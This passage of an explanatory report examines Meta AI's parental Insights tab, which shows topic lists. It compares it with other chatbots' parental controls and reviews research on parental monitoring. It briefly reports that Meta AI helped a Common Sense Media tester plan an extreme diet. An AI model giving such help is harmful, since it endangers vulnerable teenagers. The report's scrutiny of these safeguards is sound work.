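Several changes to the week would not have helped either parent. The list would be the same if Ben had asked about vaping forty times, or if Meta AI had refused to answer him. If he had asked how to tell his mother about the vaping, Relationships might have appeared as well, or instead. If he had asked ChatGPT, which most American teenagers who use chatbots use at least sometimes, nothing would have appeared.

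The two displays would differ if Meta showed only the sub-topics that matched a prompt. Ana's father would then see "physical health" and Ben's mother would see "substance use and recovery". Meta could probably do this, because the help page describes a prompt as matching a sub-topic first, which then determines the main topic. If the software works that way, Meta already has the more specific label and chooses not to show it to parents. Whether parents should see it is disputed, since Ben might not have asked his question if he had known his mother would see "substance use and recovery".

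### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has not disclosed what software sorts the prompts or how often it gets them wrong. Meta comes closest to acknowledging mistakes with the word "may" on its help page, where it writes that a prompt about coding a website "may be classified under" Technology. A parent who sees an odd topic on the list can check it only by asking the teenager.

Even a low error rate can put a false topic on many teenagers' lists, because one prompt appears to be enough to list a topic. Suppose the software wrongly files one unrelated prompt in a hundred under Health and Well-being, and a teenager sends 50 prompts in a week, none of them about health. If the errors are independent, the chance that the topic appears anyway is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The one-in-a-hundred rate is hypothetical, and the true rate could be much better or worse.

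The software can also miss a subject, though this is less likely the more often the subject comes up. If it overlooked one vaping question in five, it would miss the subject 20% of the time when a teenager asked once. If the teenager asked five times, it would have to overlook all five questions, a chance of about one in 3,000 (0.2^5). So the list is probably better at catching subjects that a teenager keeps returning to than at catching a single question, but it doesn't show parents whether a teenager asked once or repeatedly.

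Meta also hasn't explained how it picks ten topics when a teenager has raised more. Android Central called them the "top topics", which suggests that Meta picks the most frequent ones, but Meta's announcement and help page do not use that phrase. In a busy week, a single question about vaping would be among the first to be left out if Meta picks by frequency, but if it picks the most recent topics, whether the question appears would depend on the day the teenager asked it.

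The cap hides topics only if a teenager's prompts in one app cover at least eleven of the sixteen topics in a week. That is probably uncommon, though a heavy user could do it. If a parent sees fewer than ten topics, the cap has hidden nothing. Up to six more might be missing from a list of exactly ten.

The announcement and the help page do not cover whether deleting a chat removes its topic from the list, or whether photographs and spoken questions count. Teenagers will probably find out quickly what deleting a chat does, because they can see the list themselves.

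### The conversation starters

Meta presents the topics as a way to begin a conversation, and it supplies questions for parents who don't know how. Meta's *11 conversation starters to help you talk to your teen about AI* (2026) is dated 17 April, six days before the launch. Meta wrote it with the Cyberbullying Research Center, an American research group led by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. Parents can find it on the Family Center website or follow a link from the Insights tab. It suggests asking a teenager:

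- what AI has been most useful for;
- whether AI has got a friend or classmate into "an interesting situation";
- whether they would tell the parent if AI made them uncomfortable;
- what they would never tell an AI;
- whether asking AI has ever felt easier than asking a person;
- whether they know that Meta AI treats teenagers differently from adults;
- what is on their mind about a topic from the Insights list;
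- whether AI has ever told them something false;
- where their teachers and friends draw the line on schoolwork;
- what worries or puzzles them about AI;
- whether they would show the parent how they use it.

Only two of these questions, about Meta AI's rules for teenagers and about the Insights list, are specific to Meta. A parent could ask the other nine about any chatbot. Few teenagers use Meta AI more than any other chatbot, so those nine are useful in more homes than the tab is.

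Each question comes with advice, mostly to stay calm and not press. If a teenager is vague about whether they would report something uncomfortable, the advice is to "just leave it be". The question is a sensible one, because the children in Common Sense Media's March survey had rarely told a trusted adult about such things.

The advice on privacy is surprisingly frank for a company that runs a chatbot. Meta encourages parents to explain that typing to a chatbot can feel private, but what a teenager shares "is still data that lives somewhere". It suggests parents can admit that they haven't fully worked out their own habits either.

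For the Insights list, Meta suggests that parents mention a topic they've noticed their teenager looking into lately and ask what's been on the teenager's mind. Meta acknowledges that the categories are broad and don't show what the teenager asked. It recommends looking at the topics together instead of checking alone, so that the teenager doesn't feel the parent is "trying to catch them doing something wrong". It also advises parents to try not to react with alarm if something sensitive comes up.

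Ana would easily answer that question by saying that she hurt her ankle. Ben could say the same, and because he sees the same topics as his mother, he knows that nothing on her screen would contradict him. The question works only if the teenager wants to answer it. Meta may intend this, but a relaxed reply doesn't confirm that the teenager is telling the truth.

Meta's *Discover the Family Center resources hub* includes a similar prompt in a set of conversation cards. One card begins with a parent seeing on Meta AI Insights that a teenager has been looking into Health and Well-being. Meta chose that topic out of sixteen, so it evidently expects the label to worry people. In another card, a parent "discovers" that a teenager uses AI to do homework, but the card does not mention the tab.

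Meta is not quite consistent about what its assistant will discuss. The guide, which the help page reprints, gives mental health as an example of a sensitive subject on which the assistant should point to outside help "rather than have a chat". The help page's separate entry on sensitive topics names suicide and eating disorders but not mental health in general. A teenager nervous about an exam might be turned away under the first description but not under the second. Parents can't tell from the list which description is correct, since it shows the topic whether or not the assistant discussed it.

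The last suggestion, asking the teenager for a demonstration, would probably teach a parent more than the tab can. The guide describes what the parent would get as "hard to get any other way". A demonstration can also cover ChatGPT and anything else on the phone. However, the teenager has to be willing to give one and chooses what to show.

Meta lists the Cyberbullying Research Center among its "expert partners" on the resources hub. Through the center, people who study young people online helped write the guide's questions. Their involvement is not an independent review of the Insights tab, and Meta does not report having tested the questions with families.

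### The AI Wellbeing Expert Council

Meta introduced the AI Wellbeing Expert Council in the same announcement as the tab. The council advises Meta on whether its AI products for teenagers are safe and age-appropriate. Meta's staff meet with the council regularly to describe what they are building and collect feedback for the policy and product teams. According to Meta, these meetings began before the launch, and the council gave "valuable input" on the Insights tab.

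Some members come from three existing Meta advisory groups, which cover suicide and self-harm, young people, and body image. Meta added others with expertise in responsible and ethical AI. Meta lists affiliations including the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the universities of Michigan, Texas and Southern California, but doesn't name the members or say how many there are.

Meta describes the council as a group that provides input, and mentions no power to delay a product, no right to see internal test results and no plan to publish the council's advice. Android Central made the council sound more like an inspector, reporting that Meta created it "to make sure" that the chatbot's answers match a 13+ film standard. Outsiders can't tell whether the council's input on the Insights tab was a long list of objections or a few comments on the wording.

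The announcement also doesn't state who chose the members or whether Meta pays them. Meta presumably chose them, since it calls the council its own and drew part of it from its existing advisers. Payment wouldn't make the advice worthless, and experts who spend days on a company's product might reasonably expect it, but a reader would want to know.

Companies sometimes name such advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* describes each member of a similar body, so readers can see, for example, that Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is both a psychology professor at Hunter College and a co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics. Meta's earlier *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* lists outside experts the company has consulted about suicide and self-harm, including Craig Bryan of Ohio State University and Ysabel Gerrard of Sheffield University. That list doesn't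 show whether either of them sits on the new council.

In July, three months after the launch, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) referred to "ongoing consultation" with the council, as well as with the suicide and self-harm advisers and the youth advisers. Some people belong to both the council and one of the older groups, so the three are not fully separate sources of advice.

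## How much parents should see: topics, alerts or whole conversations

Meta chose to show parents the broad topics of teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, rather than every message or nothing at all. In July 2026 it added alerts for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*.

Some critics of the topic list want parents to see far more, while others think even a topic is too much to show a parent who might react violently. Critics also complain that parental tools give families a job that belongs to Meta.

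### The case for showing only topics

In the guide it wrote with the Cyberbullying Research Center, Meta defends the list of topics as a way to "open a door for conversation". A parent who sees the topic Travel can ask about it without reading a transcript, and the teenager decides how much to tell.

The guide also treats some privacy as good in itself. It suggests parents tell their teenager that it's fine to work some things out alone or with friends, because that is part of growing up. Parents would find it hard to give that advice if they were reading every chat.

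Full transcripts would also expose people who never agreed to supervision. When a teenager asks how to help a friend, the parent would learn about trouble in the friend's family. The topic list shows only "Relationships" for that conversation.

Teenagers can see the same topics as their parents, so the monitoring is at least open. CoRRiENTE says the tab is meant to let parents learn which topics come up and talk to their child if necessary, without watching closely.

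However, parents don't need a list to start a conversation, and they could ask most of the guide's questions without monitoring anything. The list gives them a reason to ask about a particular subject in a given week. That helps, but perhaps not much when the subject is as broad as Health and Well-being.

Stuff's *Meta's new AI feature lets parents track teen conversations* is more positive, concluding that parents get "a reasonably clear sense" of what a teenager uses AI for. That seems fair when it comes to whether a teenager mostly asks about films or coding, but it is much less true of the subjects that would worry a parent.

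### The case for showing more

Donna Rice Hughes, who runs the online child safety organization Enough is Enough, told CNET that the tab was a "step in the right direction" but not nearly enough of a safeguard (*Parents Can Now See What Their Kids Are Asking Meta AI About*, 2026). She wants stronger controls from all the big technology companies, and advises parents to use whatever controls exist in the meantime, including this one.

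BrightCanary, which sells monitoring software, goes much further. Its *Parents Can Now See What Their Kids Ask Meta AI* promotes a product that monitors everything a child types in any app, including conversations with Meta AI on Instagram and WhatsApp, and alerts parents in real time when something concerning appears.

BrightCanary makes money when parents find Meta's tab inadequate, but there is a good independent argument for letting parents read whole conversations. When Meta AI helped a Common Sense Media tester plan an extreme diet, the Insights tab would probably have shown only the topic "Health and Well-being". Only someone who read the conversation could have known that the assistant was making things worse. Software that recorded only the child's messages would also have missed this, because the dangerous part was the assistant's reply.

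The main argument against showing parents whole conversations is that teenagers can go elsewhere. Ardath Whynacht, a sociologist at Mount Allison University in Canada who specializes in mental health and family violence, told CNET that fear of surveillance might push children "into even more unsafe corners of the web". A girl who knows her father reads her Meta AI chats can ask ChatGPT instead. Software that monitors every app on her phone would catch that, but not a question she typed on a friend's phone.

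Meta could also show something between a topic and a transcript, such as only the sub-topic that matched a prompt. But some sub-topics nearly reveal the question. For example, "self-identity" would reveal a good deal about a boy who had asked whether he might be gay.

Meta could be more precise about some subjects than others. Its self-harm alerts already name the subject because Meta decided that a vague label was not enough. It could name drugs too and leave self-identity vague.

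How much parents see should also depend on the teenager's age. Meta describes a single list for everyone aged 13 to 17, but the case for showing parents more detail is stronger for a child who has just turned 13 than for someone a few months from adulthood.

### Parents still cannot turn Meta AI off

Some parents don't want their child talking to the chatbot at all, so they don't want a better view of the conversations. When Meta announced its plans in October 2025, Fortune reported that parents would not be able to turn the assistant off.

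That still seems to be true in December 2026. Hutchinson and CoRRiENTE both described parents' options in October, and neither mentioned a way to turn the assistant off, although CoRRiENTE's list extended to time limits and scheduled breaks.

The available substitutes are poor. The Limited Content setting restricts what the assistant will discuss but doesn't turn it off. A daily time limit covers the whole app, so it also cuts the teenager off from friends there.

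Tools from other companies help only partly. Google says parents can use its Family Link service to block a teenager's apps. They could block the separate Meta AI app this way, but to block the assistant inside Instagram, they would have to block Instagram itself.

Meta says it keeps the assistant on for its educational value. It could also argue that a teenager with a controlling parent may have few places to ask for help, and an off switch would let that parent take one away. People who worry about abusive homes might therefore prefer that parents not have the switch.

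Neither argument is very strong. Teenagers can get help with algebra from several other chatbots, and Meta was willing to let parents turn off AI characters. A chatbot built into a messaging app can also have an off switch. Snap announced in January 2024 that parents could stop My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat, from responding to their teenager.

Meta has therefore chosen not to let parents switch the assistant off, and how reasonable that is depends on how safe the assistant is. A parent who still trusts Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" rating from 2025 might object that acting on it means giving up Instagram.

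### What other companies show parents

ChatGPT is much more popular than Meta AI with American teenagers, so OpenAI's choices affect more families. The table shows what parents could see and control in late 2026.

| Chatbot | What a parent sees | Does the teenager know? | Alerts | Can a parent turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Up to ten broad topics from the last seven days | Yes, and sees the same topics | Suicide and self-harm | No |
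| ChatGPT | The teenager's settings, but no topics or chats | Yes, both must agree to link accounts | Serious self-harm concerns, possible disordered eating, and accounts closed over violence | Only during hours the parent chooses |
| Character.AI | A weekly email about activity and time spent | Yes, the teenager sets it up | Only the weekly email | Under-18s already have no open-ended chat |
| Gemini | Time spent in the app, through Family Link | Teenagers help set up supervision | For under-13s, one email at first use | Yes for under-13s; for teenagers, by blocking the app |

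OpenAI gives parents less information than Meta about ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents with linked accounts can't see conversations, chat history or live activity, and support staff won't provide a transcript even after a safety alert. A teenager could ask ChatGPT about vaping every day for a month without any sign of it reaching a parent.

OpenAI gives parents more settings. They can switch off voice conversations, image generation and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and stop OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to improve its models. They can also make new chats start in study mode, which is meant for schoolwork, or set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. CoRRiENTE's list of parents' options for Meta AI includes no switches for memory, voice or images.

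OpenAI handles consent much as Meta does. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, the teenager has to agree, and either of them can end the link at any time. A teenager in serious trouble can therefore stop the alerts by ending the link, though OpenAI would tell the parent that the teenager had done so.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, tried weekly reports first. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported the launch on 25 March 2025, when the company faced at least two lawsuits from parents alleging it was responsible for their children's self-harm or suicide. The reports include a list of the characters a teenager uses most. Futurism thought this list could help parents because the site had hosted many dangerous characters, but objected that teenagers control whether the reports are on.

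In May 2026, Character.AI still relied on teenagers to invite their parents. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes Character.AI's instructions, under which the teenager opens the settings and enters a parent's email address to invite them. A teenager can add several parents or guardians, whereas Meta and OpenAI allow only one.

By then the reports covered much less. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says people under 18 have not been able to hold open-ended chats with Character.AI's characters since 25 November 2025. That was exactly eight months after Character.AI began telling parents about the chats. Under-18s can still make videos and stories with the characters for up to two hours a day.

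Google's Gemini is the hardest to compare because its clearest rules are for younger children. Google says parents must enable Gemini before a child under 13 can use it on a supervised account. Google emails parents when the child first opens Gemini, and they can turn it off at any time.

Kinzoo, which makes apps for children, points out that parents get no further notifications and that Family Link doesn't give them a special view of how a child uses Gemini. Kinzoo has its own products to sell, but its description fits Google's. If a teenager and parent add supervision together, Family Link's general controls let the parent see how long the teenager spends in an app and block it.

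Snapchat's parental tools work on a similar principle to Meta's. Once the teenager accepts an invitation, the parent can see whom the teenager has messaged recently but not the messages. For a parent who wants to turn off the chatbot, the switch Snap announced in 2024 is more useful than anything Meta offers.

None of these companies shows parents whole conversations. Meta is unusual in regularly giving parents a list of the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI, and even BrightCanary thinks it is a shame that other platforms don't offer as much oversight.

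### When the parent is the danger

Whynacht's main objection is that abusive parents could use the Insights tab for surveillance. She has worked in prisons and with young people who have mood disorders and psychosis. She told CNET that queer and trans teenagers could suffer most because many look for support online, and called it "a sad fact" that children often need protection from their parents as much as from harm online.

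A girl in a strictly religious family might ask Meta AI about leaving her faith. Her parents would see the topic "Spirituality", and if nobody expects her to have questions about religion, that word alone may be enough for them to interrogate her. If a boy asks whether he might be gay, or whether what his father does to him counts as abuse, his parents would probably see "Relationships".

Meta's design partly addresses this. The label is vague enough for the boy to say he asked about a friend, and he can refuse supervision or end it later.

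But a violent parent may act without proof. A suspicious father who doesn't know that the sub-topics are always the same could see "self-identity" and accuse a son who had only asked what to buy his sister for her birthday. Accurate sub-topics would protect that boy but expose one who had asked about his sexuality. If the father is violent, showing him nothing would be safer for both boys.

The right to refuse supervision also protects teenagers less when they are afraid of a parent. They may be the least able to refuse, even though they have the most reason to, and Meta tells the parent if they leave supervision.

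The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, raised the same problem in September 2026 while criticizing Meta's settlement with the states. EFF (2026) argued that supervision may work for young people who have a safe relationship with a parent, but not for those who don't. It discussed contact lists, reports of time spent and notices about searches, but not the Insights tab.

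Its argument still applies to the tab, because the settlement makes supervision harder to refuse. A 17-year-old who accepts supervision to get past the new daily time limit also lets the parent see the list of topics. EFF adds that Meta has no great way to check whether the supervising adult really is the teenager's parent. In principle, a controlling older boyfriend could be the supervising adult.

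It is hard to judge how much harm the tab does in practice. Meta had only just launched it when Whynacht gave her warning, and the CNET article gives no case in which a topic led to abuse. Her knowledge of violent families makes the warning plausible but doesn't show how often such abuse happens. The risk is probably lower with a one-word topic than with a transcript.

Some teenagers may stop asking. A frightened teenager who doesn't ask about a sensitive subject that Meta AI is meant to decline may miss a referral to outside help. If they do ask, they may get only the referral, and their parent still sees the topic. That seems a poor trade-off for the teenagers Whynacht has in mind.

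Meta and Whynacht could agree on every fact about parents and still disagree about the tab. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 supervising parents would respond to a worrying topic as calmly as Meta's guide advises, and the other five would respond with threats or violence. The tab might then help a little in 95 homes and do serious damage in some of the other five. Meta can't tell from the accounts which parents would respond badly. Someone designing for the typical parent would launch the tab, but someone whose priority is preventing the worst outcomes might not.

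### When secrecy is the danger

The argument for privacy is weakest when a teenager may be about to get hurt. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, and *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the announcement, concedes that the company will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger. OpenAI prefers that to staying silent when a parent could have stepped in.

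OpenAI tries to limit the intrusion in other ways. When its software detects possible self-harm, trained people review the case before it contacts the parents. The alert describes the type of concern and may include advice, but no part of the conversation. In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it closes a teenager's account over violent activity. OpenAI does not intend these notices to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or ordinary anger.

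This approach has an advantage over a topic list, which shows harmless subjects every week and may not help a parent recognize a serious one. If a teenager shows signs of disordered eating, for example, OpenAI may notify a parent after a human review, even though it doesn't show parents topics. Meta announced its alerts for suicide and self-harm, so a parent whose daughter asks Meta AI about starving herself might see only "Health and Well-being".

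Alerts have the disadvantage of covering only the most serious cases. A teenager who is lonely or has started vaping is unlikely to trigger one. Meta now offers both topics and alerts, and in October 2026 it extended its separate alerts about repeated self-harm searches to Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, Engadget).

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called OpenAI's parental controls "a good starting point" that works best alongside family rules and regular conversations. This was friendly criticism, since OpenAI had consulted Common Sense Media about the design and published the comment in its own announcement. The comment was still much more favorable than the group's verdict on Meta AI that summer, although it was about the parental controls, not the chatbot's safety.

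Whynacht's objection also applies to alerts. If a girl is thinking about suicide because of what her stepfather does to her, and he is the supervising adult, the alert goes to him. It is also far more specific than the topic "Relationships". Without an alert she could die, but alerting him could put her in more danger.

One option would be to let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to receive alerts. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets an adult user choose one person whom OpenAI can notify about a serious concern involving suicide. People under 18 can't use it, and their alerts go to the linked parent or guardian.

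A 13-year-old might choose another 13-year-old, or an adult who is himself the danger, and most parents would want to know first. But a teenager could choose from a list that a school or child protection service had checked. That would help the girl with the violent stepfather without taking anything away from families who get on well.

### Who should make the chatbot safe

"Parental surveillance is not content moderation," Whynacht told CNET. In her view, companies like Meta are moderating less and exposing children to harm more often, and it shouldn't be a parent's job to make the product less harmful. Hughes also said that parents "simply can't continue to shoulder this burden alone". She accused Meta of putting profits over safety and pointed to its 2024 lobbying against the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress.

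Meta said in the launch announcement that the tab adds to the protections on Teen Accounts and doesn't replace them. The 13+ content setting does apply whether or not a parent supervises, and nothing in the announcement removed a safeguard. The launch of the tab is therefore not good evidence for the charge that Meta swapped moderation for parental supervision.

A better version of the complaint is that parents couldn't use the Insights tab to check Meta's product even if they wanted to, because it doesn't show them Meta AI's replies. The tab does let them keep an eye on their child.

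Seeing whole conversations would let parents check Meta AI's replies, but usually only after their teenager had read them. A parent who found a dangerous answer could talk to their own child about it but couldn't fix the assistant for other teenagers. Meta can correct a fault for every teenager at once, and outside testers such as Common Sense Media can look for faults without reading any real child's messages.

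Parental tools can still be useful. Even if a chatbot behaved perfectly, a father might not know that his son vapes, and no company can have that conversation for him. Hughes sees no conflict between using the tools and demanding more from the companies. But a parent's access to the list is not evidence that the assistant is safe.

EFF would give teenagers more of the control. In its view, time limits and scheduled pauses are useful when people of any age can set their own, but the settlement imposes them and lets only a parent loosen them. The same principle would favor letting a 16-year-old switch off Meta AI for herself. That option would do little for a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot and doesn't want to stop using it.

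Character.AI instead changed the product by ending open-ended chats for everyone under 18. Like Meta's pause on AI characters, that decision applied even to teenagers whose parents had never heard of the parental tools.

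## Whether parental supervision is used and whether it helps

The Insights tab can help a family only if the parent and teenager have set up parental supervision, and the public figures on how many have done so are old or incomplete. In August 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in a case that 29 US states brought against Meta. He couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage of teenagers' accounts with parental controls turned on, according to The New Indian Express's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

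### How many families use supervision

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on supervision by the end of 2022, which is the only published share for Instagram. A single-digit percentage of the parents in those families had adjusted their child's settings, according to a passage that Social Media Today quotes. Together, the two figures imply that fewer than one in a hundred teenagers on Instagram had a supervising parent who had changed their settings.

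The other parents may still have used the tools. A parent can check a teenager's time on Instagram without changing any settings, and can use the Insights tab just by reading it. But Meta's launch announcement didn't include a figure for how often supervising parents open Family Center.

Snapchat's figures are more precise and even lower. In written answers to the US Senate after a January 2024 hearing, Spiegel (2024), the chief executive of Snapchat's owner, Snap, reported that about 200,000 parents used its supervision tool, also called Family Center. About 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so roughly 0.7% of them had a linked parent. *Written Senate Congressional Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (2024) gives the number of American teenagers on Snapchat as more than 20 million. Even if every linked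 teenager were American, the US share would be under 2%.

Snap counted twice as many teenagers as parents, which is odd because parents probably don't average two teenagers each on Snapchat. Perhaps it counted only the parents who still used the tool but every teenager who had ever linked an account. If so, many of those teenagers had a parent who no longer used it.

Low use isn't necessarily the parents' fault. Bridgette Norring campaigns for stricter social media laws. Her son died from fentanyl in a pill that she says he bought from a dealer he met through Snapchat. In *Testimony*, Norring (2026) gave a Senate subcommittee internal company documents that had come out in lawsuits. One describes Snap's Family Center as mainly "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and the press to", rather than one to promote to everyone. Snap worried that the tool might reduce engagement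 if teenagers reacted badly to it.

Norring's collection also covers TikTok and Meta. In 2021 a TikTok employee asked about a bug that let teenagers disconnect from the app's parental link, and a colleague replied that it probably wasn't a bug, because TikTok had a hidden option to unlink. The same year, Meta discussed making some features "more challenging for parents", noting that Snapchat and TikTok confused parents and so gave teenagers a protected place. Norring chose these excerpts to support her case, and the discussion doesn't show that Meta built anything that way. Still, the excerpts are a reason not to treat low enrolment simply as a sign that parents don't care.

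### Meta's claim that enrolment doubled

When Meta launched the Insights tab in April 2026, it said the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year. Meta presented this as a sign that the tools "are proving helpful to families". In May, Mathur (2026) repeated the claim in *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms* and specified that it was about Instagram.

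Meta gave no starting number, so the doubling doesn't show how common supervision is. It could mean an increase from 1% of teenagers having a supervising parent in 2025 to 2%, or from 10% to 20%.

If the share was still under 10% in 2025, as it was in 2022, and the number of teenage users stayed about the same, doubling would bring it to no more than about a fifth. This estimate is rough because nobody outside Meta knows whether the share had changed by 2025, and the 2022 figure wasn't specifically about the US.

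Instagram (2025) announced in April that it had placed at least 54 million teenagers in Teen Accounts worldwide, and TIME later reported hundreds of millions. These figures don't measure how many parents use supervision, because Teen Accounts don't require a parent's involvement.

Enrolment can also grow without parents paying more attention. According to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), teenagers under 16 who want less protective settings have to set up supervision to get a parent's permission. The same condition applies to the 13+ content setting for everyone under 18. A 15-year-old who wants a public account might ask his mother to link her account, and Meta would count him as enrolled even if she approved the change and never opened Family Center again.

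It's hard to tell how many such teenagers there are. Instagram reported in April 2025 that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 had stayed in the default protections, which suggests around 3% had loosened them. That group is small compared with all teenagers, but it could be a large part of the supervised group if few teenagers are supervised. The two-hour limit in Meta's settlement with the states will probably lead more teenagers to enroll for the same reason.

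Meta has used a figure like this before. In December 2021 Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set reminders with the Take a Break tool kept them on, but he didn't mention how few had set one. Internal documents shown to jurors in August 2026 put adoption at 1.8%, according to SBS. Mosseri testified that use had improved significantly since then and that Meta later turned such features on by default in Teen Accounts. The example shows how an accurate percentage can make a little-used tool sound popular, but Take a Break was for teenagers themselves, not parents, so its adoption rate isn't evidence about parental supervision.

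Even on a generous estimate of enrolment, few parents would see topics in the Insights tab. Suppose 20% of American teenagers now have a supervising parent. About 20% of teenagers in a 2025 Pew survey had used Meta AI. If the two were unrelated, about 4% of teenagers would both have a supervising parent and have used Meta AI. The tab would list topics for fewer still, because it covers only the past week.

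### Project MYST

In February 2026, lawyers in two trials against Meta brought up Project MYST (the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends survey), an unpublished study that Meta had carried out with the University of Chicago. The researchers followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*. The public knows the results only from testimony and from passages quoted in court.

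The study compared parents' and teenagers' reports of parental supervision with how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use and how well they could control it. ProPakistani (2026) quotes the finding that "parental and household factors have little association" with attentiveness. The Mainstream (2026) says that neither parents' nor teenagers' reports of supervision were associated with attentiveness or control. Teenagers who had been through stressful events, such as harassment at school or family trouble, were less able to moderate their use.

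The American Bazaar went further, reporting that supervision and controls such as time limits "had little impact on kids' social media use". The quoted findings are about whether teenagers use social media attentively and feel able to control their use, not how much they use it. A teenager with a 15-minute limit might spend far less time on Instagram and still find it just as hard to stop.

The "little association" in the study is weak evidence that supervision has little impact, because parents may step in when they see a problem. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and addiction specialist, told the New Mexico jury that teenagers in the study who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to supervise them. She was a paid expert for the state and used the finding to argue that parents aren't to blame.

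An invented example shows how this could hide a real benefit. Without supervision, 100 heavy users would each spend four hours a day on an app, and 100 light users would each spend one hour. Supervision reduces daily use by an hour for a heavy user and half an hour for a light user. Parents supervise 60 of the heavy users and 20 of the light users.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Average time per day |
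|---|---|---|---|
| With supervision | 60, at 3 hours | 20, at half an hour | 2.4 hours |
| Without supervision | 40, at 4 hours | 80, at 1 hour | 2 hours |

The supervised teenagers spend more time on the app on average, even though supervision reduced use for each of them. With slightly different numbers, the two averages would match and a survey would show no association. Project MYST's result could therefore mean that supervision does nothing, or that it helps the teenagers who most need it.

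The study may also have had little to do with Meta's own tools. The quoted passages refer to parental supervision in general, which could include taking a phone away at dinner. If fewer than 10% of the families used supervision on Instagram, as in 2022, the sample would have contained fewer than 100 such families. The study also ended before Meta introduced Teen Accounts or the Insights tab.

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, cited Project MYST as evidence that Meta knew about potential harms and didn't make them public. In January, a month before the testimony, Meta complained in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers "selectively cited" its internal documents, but it didn't address this study. Meta also argued there that teenagers' mental health depends on many things besides social media, including family and school, and the finding about stressful events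 fits that view quite well. The finding about supervision is more awkward for Meta, because the article cites parental controls as part of the company's record of protecting teenagers.

In the study, one in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported using Meta's platforms compulsively. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal Meta presentation from August 2022 that gave a lower figure for teenagers. According to the presentation, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it so late at night that it was probably displacing sleep. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because a teenager may feel unable to stop without behaving in a way that Meta would classify as problematic.

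### Research on parental monitoring

Researchers use the term "parental mediation" for what parents do about their children's media use. It includes setting rules and limits (restriction), talking about what a child does online (active mediation), using the media together (co-use) and checking afterwards what the child has done (monitoring). The Insights tab is a form of monitoring, although Meta hopes it will lead parents and teenagers to talk.

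*Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* summarizes two large reviews. The first combined 52 studies with 74,159 participants and found that restricting children's use reduced screen time more than talking with them did, while talking with them and using media with them worked better for reducing risks such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content. The second covered 88 studies from 2008 to 2024 and concluded that no single approach suits everyone.

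The best support this research gives Meta's design is the finding that it helps when parents talk with their teenagers, but that supports the conversation more than the list of topics. A father who notices "Travel" and says nothing has monitored his daughter but hasn't done what the review found helpful. The results on restriction don't apply to the tab, since it doesn't limit anything.

Studies of monitoring have had mixed results. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks*, a systematic review, includes one study in which teenagers with more parental supervision were less likely to bully others online and another in which they were less likely to be bullied. In a third, parental control was unrelated to being bullied. The review's results for restriction are just as mixed, with one study finding that children with stricter rules had more contact with strangers.

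*Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction* found that teenagers whose parents monitored them more had more signs of internet addiction, while those whose parents talked with them more had fewer. Both links were stronger in early adolescence than in mid-adolescence. Parents are more likely to start checking a teenager's phone if he is up until three in the morning using it, so this doesn't show that monitoring causes addiction. For the same reason, Project MYST can't show that supervision fails.

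The tab is supposed to make parents better informed, so it matters whether monitoring does that. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?* tested whether parents' supervision and confidence predicted their awareness of how often their child ran into risks online. Parents who set more restrictions were more aware (a coefficient of 0.46, p < 0.001). Parents who observed their children's use more were not measurably more aware (−0.11, p = 0.24), and more confident parents were less aware (−0.62, p < 0.001).

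The result for observation is too uncertain to show that parents learn nothing by watching, and watching a child use a tablet differs from reading a weekly list of topics. The result for confidence raises more concern about Meta's tab. A parent who sees School, Entertainment and Travel three weeks in a row may conclude that everything is fine, even if the teenager takes personal questions to ChatGPT.

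In 2000 the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr argued that parents learn about their teenagers' lives mostly from what the teenagers choose to tell them, and much less from checking and rules. Earlier researchers had often measured "monitoring" by asking how much parents knew, then credited parents' vigilance when the children of well-informed parents got into less trouble. If Stattin and Kerr are right, much of the credit belongs to teenagers who talk to their parents, perhaps because they have less to hide or get on better with them.

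This is probably the finding that applies best to the Insights tab, because the usefulness of a one-word topic depends heavily on what the teenager tells the parent about it. If a boy would have told his mother about his vaping anyway, the list of topics adds little, and it could do harm if he feels watched and tells her less about everything else.

### What parents say they want to see

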